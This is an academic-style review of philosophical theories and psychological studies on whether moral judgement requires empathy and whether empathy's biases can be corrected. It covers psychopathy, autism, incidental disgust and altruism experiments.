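Suppose the rich man was slightly deaf and never heard the question. The beggar still gets no coffee and may be just as hurt, but the woman would no longer blame the man. Kauppinen argues that a simple mechanism for responding to suffering can't explain why moral rules distinguish intended harm from accidents, and harm that someone uses as a means from harm that is a side effect. He thinks rules like these probably come from imagining both people's situations.

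He also points out that distant suffering upsets people less than suffering nearby, yet they don't adopt a rule that hurting distant people is less bad. Nichols can explain this more easily, because a rule against hurting people already covers distant people. But Nichols still has to explain why societies adopted such a broad rule. On his theory, rules that match people's feelings are more likely to survive, but the theory isn't meant to explain where the rules came from. Kauppinen finds it very implausible that people began with a large stock of random rules and kept the ones that suited their feelings.

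### Prinz: anger, guilt, disgust and admiration

Prinz agrees with Hume that a moral judgement is a feeling of praise or blame, but he denies that the feeling has to come from empathy. On his view, the woman's judgement that the rich man acted wrongly is her anger at him. If the man later condemned himself, his judgement would be guilt. Prinz takes approval to be admiration. He draws on surveys by Paul Rozin and colleagues, which link anger to harm and violated rights, disgust to acts that people see as polluting the body, and contempt to offences against the community, such as vandalism.

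These emotions mostly differ from what the people involved feel. When someone buys the beggar a coffee, the beggar feels grateful, the giver feels kindness or pity, and the woman watching feels admiration. Admiration makes her look up to the giver, whereas gratitude would make her want to give something in return and pity would make her look down on someone. So her approval doesn't copy the beggar's feeling, and it doesn't copy the giver's either, though Slote's theory requires it to.

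Anger is a harder case for Prinz, because the beggar is angry too and the woman may have caught it from him. Prinz answers that victims often aren't angry. A man who hasn't noticed that a thief took his wallet feels no anger, but an onlooker can be furious. He adds that the victim's anger is already a kind of disapproval, so sharing it cannot be how disapproval begins. This is a good reason to think that some disapproval doesn't come from empathy, but the woman's may still have come from sharing the beggar's.

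Prinz thinks people acquire these reactions largely through punishment and imitation. A girl whose parents scold her for being mean comes to feel bad about meanness, and she copies their anger when other children are mean. After that, seeing an act as mean is enough to make her angry about it. Kauppinen replies that this doesn't explain why parents punish meanness rather than something else. Prinz can say that the parents learned to do so from their own parents, but then the same question arises about the grandparents.

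Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out Prinz's argument for identifying the judgement with the emotion:

1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgement.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgement.
3. If they are both necessary and sufficient, they constitute it.
4. So moral judgements consist of emotions.

Eggers notes that this argument relies on the third premise without stating it. The premise is doubtful because, even if every animal with a heart had kidneys and vice versa, having a heart would not consist in having kidneys.

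Jones (2006) attacks the claim that emotion is sufficient for moral judgement. Prinz had supported this claim partly with the experiment in which hypnotised people felt disgust at an ordinary word. Jones argues that these people grasp moral concepts only if they would withdraw their verdict on learning that the hypnosis fully explained it. Suppose the woman at the bus stop realises that she is angry with the rich man only because her bus is late. She may take back her verdict and still feel angry, and if that can happen, her anger was not the judgement.

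Prinz also has more trouble than Nichols explaining how someone too tired to feel anything can still make a moral judgement. He could say that she is reporting how she is disposed to feel, but then her present judgement is not itself an emotion.

### Kauppinen: resentment on another's behalf

Kauppinen agrees with Prinz that anger is closer to moral disapproval than a chill is, but thinks empathy can explain the anger. He distinguishes sharing someone's pleasure or pain from sharing their resentment or gratitude. Resentment responds to another person's disregard, so the beggar would stop resenting the rich man if he learned the man was deaf. When the woman imagines being the beggar, she feels the same kind of resentment.

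She could also imagine being the rich man. He would say that he has worked hard for his money and can't stop for every beggar, and that pity discourages people from relying on themselves. From his position she might even resent the beggar for living off other people's work. She cannot take on both feelings without being torn, so she has to strengthen or weaken one of them, which psychologists call emotion regulation.

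She could easily stop feeling torn by joining the rich man for cocktails and forgetting the beggar, but she would then be at odds with everyone who takes the beggar's side. Kauppinen thinks that people best avoid such conflicts by taking up an impartial standpoint, roughly as Hume and Smith described, and setting aside ideals that others may not share. With practice they do this without noticing.

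The rich man's ideal of self-reliance can't settle how much of the woman's resentment would remain, because the beggar need not share that ideal. But not everybody expects strangers to hand over their coins, while nearly everybody expects strangers not to treat them with contempt. The woman may therefore end up condemning the way the man refused more than the refusal itself.

Kauppinen also has an answer to the case of the unnoticed theft. Suppose a woman believes her partner spent last night gambling with a friend, and the friend knows that the partner was actually cheating on her. The friend can imagine being in her situation and knowing the truth, and so feel angry on her behalf, although she is content. An onlooker can feel for the man who hasn't noticed that his wallet is gone in the same way.

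On Kauppinen's account, someone who morally disapproves of an act resents it and also expects others to disapprove of it, whatever any authority says. A man may be angry with his computer without expecting everyone else to be, so his anger is not moral disapproval.

Like Smith, Kauppinen thinks that people make most judgements by applying general rules, without going through all this each time. They first form the rules through regulated empathy in simple cases and then teach them to their children. The woman can therefore judge without feeling anything, as in Nichols's theory, but Kauppinen also uses empathy to explain how people came to have the rules. He limits the theory to judgements about what people owe one another, so he doesn't have to explain why someone condemns a harmless breach of religious custom.

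There is some evidence that people can regulate their feelings in roughly this way. Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israelis a presentation likely to make them angry with Palestinians, and asked some of them to respond as scientists would, coldly and with detachment. These participants reported less anger than the others and were more supportive of conciliatory policies. A later experiment, which used the real Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, found a similar effect that was still present five months later. Kauppinen admits that a scientist's detachment differs from an impartial spectator's sympathy, and that the researchers didn't ask for moral judgements. The instructions may also have only dulled people's feelings, without making anyone feel more for the other side.

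A more serious difficulty is that Kauppinen traces the motive for regulating one's feelings mainly to the need to get along with other people. The rich man has little need to get along with beggars, and the friends at the casino he does need to get along with may agree with him. Kauppinen can reply that anyone who takes up the impartial standpoint properly will have to consider the beggar. But the need to get along with others gives powerful people only a weak reason to take it up properly when those they mistreat can't cause them much trouble.

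### What each theory predicts about people without empathy

Slote predicts that people with no affective empathy cannot fully understand moral claims. He compares them to blind people hearing others talk about the colour red. A psychopath may have an obligation to help his daughter even though he can't fully grasp it, just as a rose is red even if a blind man can't see its colour. Slote contrasts him with a father who neglects his daughter because he is absorbed in a second marriage. This father has enough empathy to make moral judgements, so others can probably get him to see what he owes her.

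Slote expects many autistic people to be capable of morality. An autistic child may miss the signs that he has hurt someone but still feel bad when his parents explain it to him. If some autistic people turned out never to feel bad about hurting others, Slote would deny that they had a fully developed capacity for morality.

Nichols's theory predicts that people who feel no distress at others' suffering can learn the rule against hurting people but will treat it much as they treat a dress code. It also predicts that, if they can feel disgust, they will still think spitting in the glass is wrong even if the host allows it.

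On Prinz's theory, someone who lacked only empathy could still feel anger, guilt, disgust and admiration, and so would make much the same moral judgments as other people. Prinz thinks psychopaths fail morally mainly because they feel little fear or sadness and so learn little from punishment.

Kauppinen's theory predicts that people with no empathy will make acceptable moral judgements only by borrowing them from others. They could condemn the rich man if someone had taught them a rule against turning beggars away. Kauppinen expects them to do badly when their learned rules conflict or don't cover the case, however well they reason. In 2016 he knew of no study that had tested this.

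## Whether moral judgement needs empathy

The claim that morality needs empathy can mean that people must empathise with someone every time they judge an action right or wrong. It can also mean that a child who never empathised would never learn to make such judgements, or that without empathy a judgement would not move anyone to act. These claims are independent. For example, an accountant may condemn a tax fraud without thinking of anyone it harms, but may still have first learned what wrongdoing is by feeling for a crying playmate.

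Prinz rejects all three claims. His arguments are mainly about affective empathy, and he has a better opinion of concern.

### Condemning an act with nobody to feel for

In September 2015, photographs of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach shocked people across Europe. Many seem to have decided only then that rich countries had a duty to help refugees, although they already knew that large numbers of people were risking their lives to escape the war. Kauppinen thinks that empathy best explains the change. Hardly anyone denies that empathy can influence moral judgements in this way, but people might have reached the same judgement without it.

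Prinz gives examples of moral judgements made without empathy. A woman whose bicycle has been stolen is outraged, but it makes little sense to say that she empathises with herself. People call Nero a despot without picturing anybody he harmed. Tax evasion has victims in some sense, but they are so hard to identify that few people who condemn it think of them. On Prinz's account, seeing an act as stealing is enough to make people angry, whether or not they consider how the owner feels.

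*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) reports another of Prinz's examples, in which someone empathises with five patients who need organs and begins to wonder whether killing a healthy person for his organs would be so bad. This example is less persuasive, because one can also empathise with the healthy person.

Prinz also uses wrongs that seem to have no victim. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked American students about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. Many students condemned it, and some still did after admitting that they couldn't say why. Eggers doubts that these students had run out of reasons. In one interview, a student objected that such couples tend to have deformed children. When the interviewer pointed out that the pair had used both a condom and the pill, the student answered that "the safest sex is abstinence". This student may still have been thinking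 of a child as a possible victim, so tax evasion is a better example for Prinz than incest.

Passos-Ferreira (2015), in *In defense of empathy*, grants that people often condemn things on a gut feeling without empathising first, but holds that a gut feeling counts as a moral attitude only in someone who is able to reach such attitudes through empathy. This protects the claim from Prinz's examples. But if a man who had never empathised with anyone was furious about tax evasion and could explain exactly what was unfair about it, she would have to deny that he was making a moral judgement. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it needs some support besides the theory that empathy is necessary.

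Kauppinen's defence is more promising. On his account, empathy helps to explain how people came to have their moral rules, but people don't need empathy each time they apply those rules, so none of Prinz's examples counts against him. But he admits that if another explanation of the rules is correct, such as an innate moral grammar, empathy isn't necessary for acquiring them either.

### Hypnosis, sticky desks and bitter drinks

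Prinz thinks that moral judgement needs emotion but not empathy. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, thinks it needs neither. He argues that people reach most moral judgements by inference, often fast and unconscious, about what an action caused and what the agent intended. If a woman puts poison in a colleague's coffee because she took it for sugar, people condemn her far less than if she had meant to kill him. A sentimentalist can accept this, since people are also less angry about accidents. The dispute is over whether the anger adds anything to the judgement beyond what the beliefs behind it contribute.

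This is hard to test with anger, because anger at a thief comes with the belief that he had no right to the money. Experimenters have therefore mostly used incidental disgust, which comes from a source unrelated to the action being judged. In Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment, subjects rated a story about bribery on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). The average rating was 78.73 without the disgust and 91.28 with it, so the disgust made people harsher about something they already condemned. May adds that the subjects were all highly hypnotisable, and that disgust affected their ratings of only a minority of the stories.

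Other researchers seated people at a dirty desk, exposed them to a foul smell or gave them a bitter drink, and also reported harsher judgements. In 2015, Landy and Goodwin, in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, combined about fifty such experiments with more than 5,000 participants. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 of a standard deviation, which would be about two points on a 100-point scale if ratings typically differed from the average by 20 points. The published experiments showed a small effect and the unpublished ones showed none. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, Landy and Goodwin put the effect at −0.01, practically zero. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two further studies, with 1,412 participants in total, which also found no direct effect.

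Sentimentalists can reply that incidental disgust is the wrong thing to test. On their view, people condemn embezzlement because it makes them angry, and food left on a desk gives them no reason to think worse of it. If they ignore the mess, this may only show that they know where their disgust comes from. This is a good reply, and May's own point about anger supports it. If nobody can separate anger at a theft from beliefs about the theft, then experiments with dirty desks don't show that anger plays no part in the judgement. But the experiments do deprive sentimentalists of evidence that many of them had relied on.

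The review *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?* concludes that people reliably feel emotions about the conduct they are judging only when it affects them or someone they value. This conclusion is a problem for anyone who thinks a moral judgement is a feeling the judge has at the time, since people also condemn what strangers do to strangers. It is less of a problem for Nichols, who uses feelings only to explain why certain rules count as moral.

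Nichols tested his own theory with disgust caused by the act itself, such as a dinner guest snorting and spitting into his napkin. Easily disgusted people judged the act more serious than others did, and its wrongness less dependent on what any authority says, but they were no more likely to call it impermissible. Edward Royzman and colleagues later did not find the same result when they used a much larger sample and measured people's sensitivity to disgust two weeks before asking about the transgressions, so that the answers to one set of questions would not influence the other.

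None of this research tested empathy. A bitter drink does not make people empathise with anyone, so if the experiments had worked, they would have supported Prinz's view that other emotions can produce moral judgements without empathy. The experiments also raised people's emotions, but to find out whether people need a feeling in order to judge, researchers have to study people who lack it.

### Being moved by a judgement

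Someone may accept all this and still think that moral judgements without empathy don't lead people to act. A man can agree that he should give to charity and never send the money, and perhaps he would send it if he felt for the people it would help.

Prinz answers that empathy is a weak motive. Research suggests that it leads people to help when helping requires little or no sacrifice, and he remarks that few people would cross a street to give a homeless person a dime. The best evidence against him comes from the psychologist Daniel Batson. After Batson's team encouraged participants to empathise with another participant, some were willing to take electric shocks in her place rather than watch her receive them. Prinz objects that they may have expected to feel guilty if they refused and pleased with themselves if they agreed. Batson had tried to rule out each motive separately, but not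 both together. Prinz wants an experiment in which people expect neither feeling, and concedes that it would be hard to design.

He can refute the claim that empathy is necessary without this objection, because people also act on their moral judgements out of guilt or anger. A shopper may return excess change because he would feel guilty keeping it, without imagining how the loss would affect the cashier. Conservatives have campaigned hard against same-sex marriage with little empathy for the couples.

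Losing some emotional capacities may still weaken the link between judgement and action. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study of 102 students who considered dilemmas where harming someone would bring about a greater good. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do the harm, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The participants were students responding to imaginary situations, and psychopathic traits include more than a lack of empathy. In a study of criminal offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, although separate components of psychopathy did predict them.

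*Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* objects that Prinz has reduced moral competence to judging, learning to judge and acting on judgements. It adapts a thought experiment by the French philosopher Condillac, who imagined a statue coming to life. In the paper's version, the statue is taught moral principles, applies them and acts on the results, but the principles are just one more set of rules to it. A fully competent moral agent would also feel bound by other people's demands and spontaneously care how they fare, which may require empathy.

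Most people would agree that the statue lacks something important, but this defence doesn't show that the statue can't judge, so it doesn't refute Prinz's narrower conclusion. In this defence, "empathy" also has a broader meaning than Prinz gives it, so a person can empathise without feeling what the other person feels. Caring how others fare is then close to what Prinz calls concern, which he recommends, so the disagreement is much smaller than the papers' titles suggest.

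### Learning right from wrong

According to the psychologist R. J. R. Blair, normal children feel bad when they see someone in distress, and this makes them stop what they are doing. A boy who hits another child and sees him cry comes to associate the bad feeling with hitting. Adults can help by drawing his attention to the crying child, a method psychologists call induction. A child who felt nothing at the sight could learn that teachers punish hitting, but he would not understand what was bad about it.

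Prinz traces moral learning to punishment and imitation, and thinks that different punishments can produce different emotions. A girl who has hurt another child feels fear if she is shouted at, sadness if she loses a treat, and shame if she is sent away from the others. In each case she may also fear losing her parents' love. Once the punishment begins, she can feel all of this without thinking about the child she hurt.

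Passos-Ferreira replies that copying works for emotions that show on the face, such as fear or anger, but not for guilt or admiration. To learn guilt, a child has to grasp what the guilty person thinks he has done and to whom, which the guilty person's expression doesn't reveal. She limits her claim to human beings as they are, and accepts that there could be moral systems without empathy.

Prinz's account may also rely on more empathy than he admits. In his earlier work on imitation, he says that children "catch" the feelings of the people around them, including their distress. If a girl catches outrage from her mother, she feels an emotion that she takes her mother to have, which is what Prinz means by empathy. He could answer that she only learns to behave angrily and that her own anger comes later. Or he could say that she needs to share the feelings of the person who punishes her but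 not those of the victim. The second reply would defeat Blair's account, but it would not show that a child could learn morality without any affective empathy.

Prinz also argues from timing. Children distinguish moral from conventional rules before the age of three, but he cites a study by Nancy Eisenberg-Berg as showing that empathy enters their moral reasoning only in high school. Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 American schoolchildren four stories about conflicts between one person's needs and another's. In one, a poor village with just enough food had to decide whether to help a neighbouring village that had lost its crops in a flood. Older pupils gave more clearly empathic reasons. Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, points out that the task asks a seven-year-old to take the position of an entire village and feel for faceless strangers. Even so, the younger children often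 said things like "I'd help because he's hungry".

A child could give that reason without sharing anyone's hunger. But the study doesn't show that empathy arrives late, and Borg notes that children comfort one another by about the age of one. She thinks the developmental claim could still be true, at least for moral thinking about helping people rather than obeying prohibitions.

### Psychopathic offenders

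Psychopathy seems to offer a test, because psychopaths typically feel little empathy or remorse. In 1995, Blair gave the moral/conventional task to psychiatric hospital patients, some of whom the law classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. He told them stories about transgressions and asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong if nobody in authority had forbidden it. The other patients distinguished moral from conventional transgressions on all three questions, and the psychopaths did so on none.

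Many philosophers have concluded that psychopaths don't understand morality. But Blair's psychopaths tended to insist that talking in class would be wrong whatever the teacher said, whereas one might expect someone without empathy to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting a child as wrong only because the teacher forbids it. One explanation is that prisoners and patients condemn everything because they want to look good. *Psychopaths and blame* notes that Blair's sample was small. In a follow-up that Blair and colleagues published the same year, the psychopaths did rate moral transgressions as more serious than conventional ones, though they still made no distinction on the other two questions.

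Blair also found that psychopaths were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained their answers. A wish to impress the interviewer doesn't explain this as easily, since mentioning the victim would help a prisoner make a good impression.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They told prison inmates that the community regarded only half of the listed acts as moral violations, and asked them to pick out which. Scores on the standard psychopathy checklist, which covers both personality and past offences, did not predict how accurately inmates sorted the acts. May reports this as evidence that psychopaths understand morality better than Blair's results suggest. However, inmates who scored high on two parts of the checklist, emotional deficits and antisocial traits, sorted the acts less accurately. The study therefore casts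 doubt on the idea that psychopaths are generally unable to recognise moral violations, but leaves some support for the idea that emotional deficits matter. Inmates could also have sorted the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which people high in psychopathy seemed to differ from others both in what they thought society accepts and in what they accepted themselves.

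The task may not measure moral understanding at all. Heidi Maibom, a philosopher who favours a rationalist account of psychopathy, has pointed out that some rules depend on authority and still seem moral. If a council lets people speak only when they hold the talking stick, someone who talks without it is rude, and many would say he has acted wrongly, even though the council could abolish the rule.

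Maibom and May also argue that psychopaths reason badly. They are impulsive and easily distracted, overestimate themselves, and learn little from punishment. May retells the case of a burglar who was annoyed that an old man wouldn't stop screaming, beat him into submission, and then lay down and slept until the police woke him. The burglar seems to have been as bad at looking after his own interests as other people's. Psychopaths also have trouble recognising sad and frightened faces, according to a meta-analysis of 20 studies, so they may miss some of the facts that a moral judgement depends on.

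Passos-Ferreira's account can accommodate the emotional deficits. Someone who rarely feels fear can hardly share another person's fear, so weak fear may impair moral development by impairing empathy. On Prinz's account, weak fear and sadness impair moral development directly. Psychopaths have deficits in both empathy and these emotions, so studying them cannot show which explanation is right.

The evidence from brain injuries is also inconclusive. Damage in adulthood to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, seems to affect mainly motivation. Steven Anderson and colleagues studied people who had suffered such damage very early in life and found that they judged social dilemmas selfishly, which suggests that emotion may matter more while people are learning to make moral judgements. But the study had only two patients, and both also had difficulty planning and reasoning.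 May accepts that normal moral development might require emotions, because they direct a young child's attention to what matters before the child can reason well. He thinks an adult who has learned to make moral judgements no longer needs emotions to do so.

### Autistic people

Some philosophers have argued that autistic people lack empathy and still judge well. If they are right, the developmental claim is false. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children without severe intellectual difficulties drew the moral/conventional distinction. Jeanette Kennett argues that autistic people can become conscientious moral agents without relying on empathy, because they can care about doing the right thing and work out what it is by reasoning. She takes this to support Kant against Hume. Victoria McGeer agrees that autistic people can be moral without much empathy, but thinks that other feelings, including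 a concern for people, still motivate them.

The argument depends on which kind of empathy autistic people find difficult. Passos-Ferreira draws on research suggesting that many of them have trouble working out what others think and feel (cognitive empathy), but do respond emotionally when they see someone in distress (affective empathy). The autistic children Blair tested reacted normally to disturbing photographs. The autistic child Slote describes, who feels bad once his parents explain that he has hurt someone, has trouble with cognitive empathy but doesn't lack affective empathy. If most autistic people are like him, they are no counterexample to the claim that moral development needs affective empathy. As Nichols has argued, they are more of a problem for theories on which people learn morality by imagining themselves in other people's situations.

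Prinz prefers another explanation of the photographs, that perhaps the children were upset by them without thinking of the people in them as suffering. Michael Lombardo and colleagues found in 2007 that autistic people scored lower than others on six measures of empathy but high on personal distress. Peter Hobson and colleagues reported something similar from interviews with parents, who said that their autistic children were affected by other people's moods but less often showed concern or guilt. But parents can only report what their children show, and a child may feel concern without showing it in the usual way.

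Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith suggest that autistic people might follow moral rules as if they were conventions. Autistic people are indeed more likely than others to describe a wrong as breaking a rule rather than as hurting someone. But if they regarded all rules as conventions, it would be hard to explain why the children in Blair's study distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. The evidence suggests that people can acquire a good deal of moral understanding despite serious difficulty with cognitive empathy. It doesn't show that they can do so without affective empathy, because it is doubtful that the people in these studies lacked it.

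### What would settle the developmental claim

Empathy does not seem necessary for making a particular moral judgement or acting on one, since people do both without it. It is still an open question whether humans need empathy to develop the ability to make moral judgements. According to Borg, finding a group of people who lack empathy but have intact moral understanding would show that humans do not need it.

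To be convincing, such a study would need people who had lacked affective empathy since infancy but had normal fear, sadness and reasoning. Someone who lost empathy at thirty might still rely on what he had learned through it. Researchers would have to present unfamiliar cases and ask for reasons, since anyone can memorise that hitting is wrong. If these people judged new cases as well as others do, and cited harm to the victim as a reason that holds even when an authority permits the act, the developmental claim would be false. If they could only repeat the rules, the claim would gain support that research on psychopathy has not yet provided.

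A study could look for such people by following children from infancy and measuring their fear separately from their response to others' distress. It would also have to measure concern separately, because a child might never share another's misery and still want to relieve it. If these children turned out to be good moral judges, moral development might require concern rather than affective empathy.

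## Whether empathy's biases can be corrected

Even if people can make moral judgements without empathy, they might judge and act better if they empathised more. Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom think they would often act worse. Bloom's book *Against Empathy* (2016), which shares its title with Prinz's paper, criticises affective empathy. He has a much better opinion of compassion.

In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) quote Bloom's charges against empathy and reply to them. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, because people feel for those who are close by, familiar or like themselves and overlook everybody else. He calls it "innumerate" because nobody can empathise with more than one or two people at once, so a single victim may move people more than a thousand do. He also thinks that empathy makes people respond to immediate suffering and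 neglect the later effects of their help, and that feeling for a victim can make people cruel to whoever hurt or threatened him.

Peterson's *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* (2017) retells two of Bloom's examples. In 1987 a one-year-old American girl called Jessica was trapped in a well, and strangers gave large sums to her family, although the money did not help to get her out. In 2005 a young American woman disappeared on a trip to Aruba. Bloom contrasts the attention she received with that given to the genocide then under way in Darfur.

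Prinz adds that jurors give harsher sentences when victims are visibly upset and lighter ones when defendants look sorry, though a calm victim may have suffered just as much. He concludes that empathy is "intrinsically biased". In his view, it links two individuals, and its function is arguably to align the feelings of people in a close relationship. Hume thought that taking up a common point of view would correct this bias. Prinz calls that bad psychology, because people rarely take up such a viewpoint and empathy probably stops them.

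Peterson objects that this case against empathy works only if empathy is a fixed trait, like eye colour. If people could learn to empathise more fairly, they would have no reason to give up empathy. But Bloom and Prinz could accept that people can improve their empathy a little and still recommend something that works better.

### A sick child on a waiting list

*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995) provides the best experimental evidence that empathy leads to favouritism. Participants heard an interview with a fictional terminally ill child called Sheri Summers, who was on a waiting list for a drug that would improve her remaining life. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. They then offered everyone the chance to move her up the list, explaining that this would push back children who had waited longer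 or were in greater need. Peterson reports that 73% of those who had imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with a minority of the others.

This looks like what Bloom describes, but the researchers measured empathy by asking people how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt. These words describe empathic concern, and nobody checked whether participants shared any of Sheri's distress. Bloom and Prinz want concern to replace affective empathy, so the experiment counts against their remedy at least as much as against affective empathy. Persson and Savulescu make the same complaint in general terms, arguing that people feel more compassion for friends than for strangers, and for one identifiable person than for an anonymous mass.

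Batson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants assigned other people to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one of these people were more likely to favour that person, but they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy changed what they did without changing what they thought was right. This seems to fit Hume's view that people love a faithful servant more than Brutus without calling the servant a better man, but it also shows that participants' moral judgement did not always govern their actions. When the unfairness is less obvious than it was in the laboratory, people may well persuade themselves that the person they feel for deserves to go first.

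It is also unclear which instruction changed participants' behaviour. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets report in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* that short exercises could make people less empathic but not more so. If that was true of Batson's participants, those who imagined Sheri's feelings may have behaved much as people ordinarily do, and the instruction to be objective may have made the others unusually fair. Bloom would welcome this reading because it implies that favouritism is normal and that a little detachment reduces it.

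### One child or eight

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to give money for medicine, either for one sick child or for a group of eight. In both cases they supplied each child's name, age and picture. Peterson reports that people were willing to give more to the one child than to all eight.

Peterson doubts that this shows anything about empathy. Participants' ratings of their sympathy and compassion did not explain the difference, but their ratings of distress did, and distress is a feeling about one's own discomfort. He also questions whether the donors did anything wrong, since someone with 80 dollars to give could reasonably wonder whether to give it all to one child or ten dollars to each of eight. This defence is weak, because that uncertainty is no reason to give the eight children less than 80 dollars in total.

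Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic studied a related preference in 2007 by comparing donations to a named victim with donations to unnamed victims described only by statistics. People gave more to the named victim. Prinz cites their work as evidence that people feel little compassion for large groups of victims. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the research with a large sample and did not find the effect, so Bloom may have generalised too quickly from cases like Jessica's.

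The charge of innumeracy doesn't depend on these experiments, though, because no one can feel a thousand times as sad about a thousand deaths as about one.

### Needles, rivals and enemies

In 2009, Xiaojing Xu and colleagues scanned the brains of white and Chinese participants while they watched videos of a needle pricking a person's cheek or a cotton bud touching it. Brain regions associated with empathy for pain, including part of the anterior cingulate cortex, responded more strongly to the needle when the person was of the viewer's own race.

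Prinz takes this to show that people empathise more with those who resemble them. Peterson finds this interpretation plausible but points out that the strength of the response didn't match participants' scores on an empathy questionnaire. The participants also made no decisions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have treated the two groups differently.

*Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) comes closer to behaviour, though it measures only intentions to help. In its first experiment, empathy had more effect on these intentions when the person in need came from the participant's own culture. The second experiment found the same with groups that the researchers had created in the laboratory. This result matters more, because members of such groups have no shared history or language that could explain the difference. Both results concern how strongly empathy motivates people to help,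 so a person could feel just as sorry for an outsider and still be less inclined to help.

The charge that empathy leads to cruelty is harder to test. Persson and Savulescu reply that empathy doesn't make anyone angry with an attacker. They think people already tend to retaliate when they or those they care about are harmed, and that empathy with the victim only amplifies the anger, while empathy with the attacker can restrain it. This seems true but not very reassuring. If a crowd hears that a stranger has assaulted a local child, its members will empathise with the child and not with the stranger, so empathy will amplify their anger rather than restrain it.

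Research suggests that concern can contribute to political hostility too. Earlier American findings linked empathic concern to greater hostility between supporters of rival parties, and found no effect of perspective-taking. Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher repeated and extended that work in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, and concluded that the two do have opposite effects. Someone who feels warmly towards her own side may dislike the other side more for threatening it. If so, Bloom can't avoid the problem by recommending compassion.

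### Whether empathy makes people care about others at all

Empathy's biases are worth correcting only if empathy itself is valuable. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue that empathic emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person, rather than to relieve the helper's own distress.

In a 1981 electric-shock experiment, Batson's team tried to separate concern for another person from the desire to end one's own distress by letting some participants leave easily. Someone who only wanted to end her own distress should then leave. The researchers also led some participants to think the student who seemed to be receiving the shocks was much like them, which they expected to increase empathy. According to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023), a teaching guide, 91% of the high-empathy participants who could easily leave chose to take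 the shocks instead, compared with 18% of the low-empathy ones.

Critics proposed other selfish motives. Participants may have helped because they knew the sad feeling would stay with them after they left the room. In summaries of his later book, Batson answers that two experiments by Eric Stocks varied whether people could escape the feeling as well as the sight of the victim, and that both supported altruism. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that Batson's methods make people see the victim as part of themselves, so helping her isn't purely unselfish. Prinz doesn't think this objection weakens Batson's case much, since identifying with someone is so close to empathising with her.

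People may also have helped because they feared looking selfish. Jim Fultz and colleagues tested this in 1986 by varying whether anyone else would know if a participant helped. Their samples were small, and McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe repeated one of the experiments with about 280 people in *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation or Concern About Social Evaluation?* (2022). Participants read a note from a student in need and could volunteer up to ten hours of their time. They volunteered no more when others would know about it, which fits Batson's view. But those who had imagined the student's feelings didn't volunteer significantly more than the others, and that was the effect Batson's theory was supposed to explain. People who reported more concern did volunteer more, but they may have been more helpful to begin with.

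There is decent evidence that empathic concern and helping go together, but less evidence that a short instruction to imagine someone's feelings makes people help. The 1981 experiment is also awkward to use against Bloom, because the researchers raised empathy by making the victim seem similar to the participants. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson denies that concern depends on similarity and treats the wish to uphold a moral principle as a separate motive from altruism. On that view, the people who moved Sheri up the list wanted both to help her and to be fair, and their wish to help her was stronger.

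### Imagining people on purpose

Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy is biased when left alone, but think people can partly correct it by reasoning. Their argument depends on defining empathy as imagining what another person feels, rather than feeling it. Someone who sees a man hit his thumb with a hammer imagines the pain without having a sore thumb herself. Since people can imagine things on purpose, on this definition they have some control over their empathy.

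Their simplest example involves only one person. A man who learns that he will be in severe pain this afternoon imagines it at once and looks for a way to avoid it. If he learns that smoking may cause him severe pain in twenty years, he hardly pictures it. But he can reason that the later pain will be just as real when it comes, make himself imagine it, and so become more willing to give up cigarettes. He will probably never care about it as much as about pain this afternoon.

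People can treat others in the same way. A woman who finds a homeless man repulsive may realise that his dirty clothes don't make his suffering matter less, and deliberately picture what his nights are like. If an earthquake has injured a thousand people, she can imagine one of them and then remind herself that each of the others is suffering as badly.

In Sheri's case, imagining a sicker child lower down the list would probably have made a participant less inclined to move Sheri up. But she would first have had to think that the other child's claim deserved consideration, and her sympathy for Sheri gave her no reason to think so. Someone considering the thousand earthquake victims can imagine one of them to understand how bad an injury is, then multiply by a thousand. In both cases, the principle that everyone's suffering counts equally determines where the person should direct her empathy,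 and empathy makes her care about the result.

Persson and Savulescu more or less accept this division of labour. They grant that people may devise the best policies without empathy, but doubt that people will act on those policies without it. Their disagreement with Bloom is therefore mainly about motivation. Bloom even says that if he could design a child, he would be wary of removing its empathy, provided the child could direct and override it by reasoning. Persson and Savulescu reply that empathy guided by reason is exactly what they recommend.

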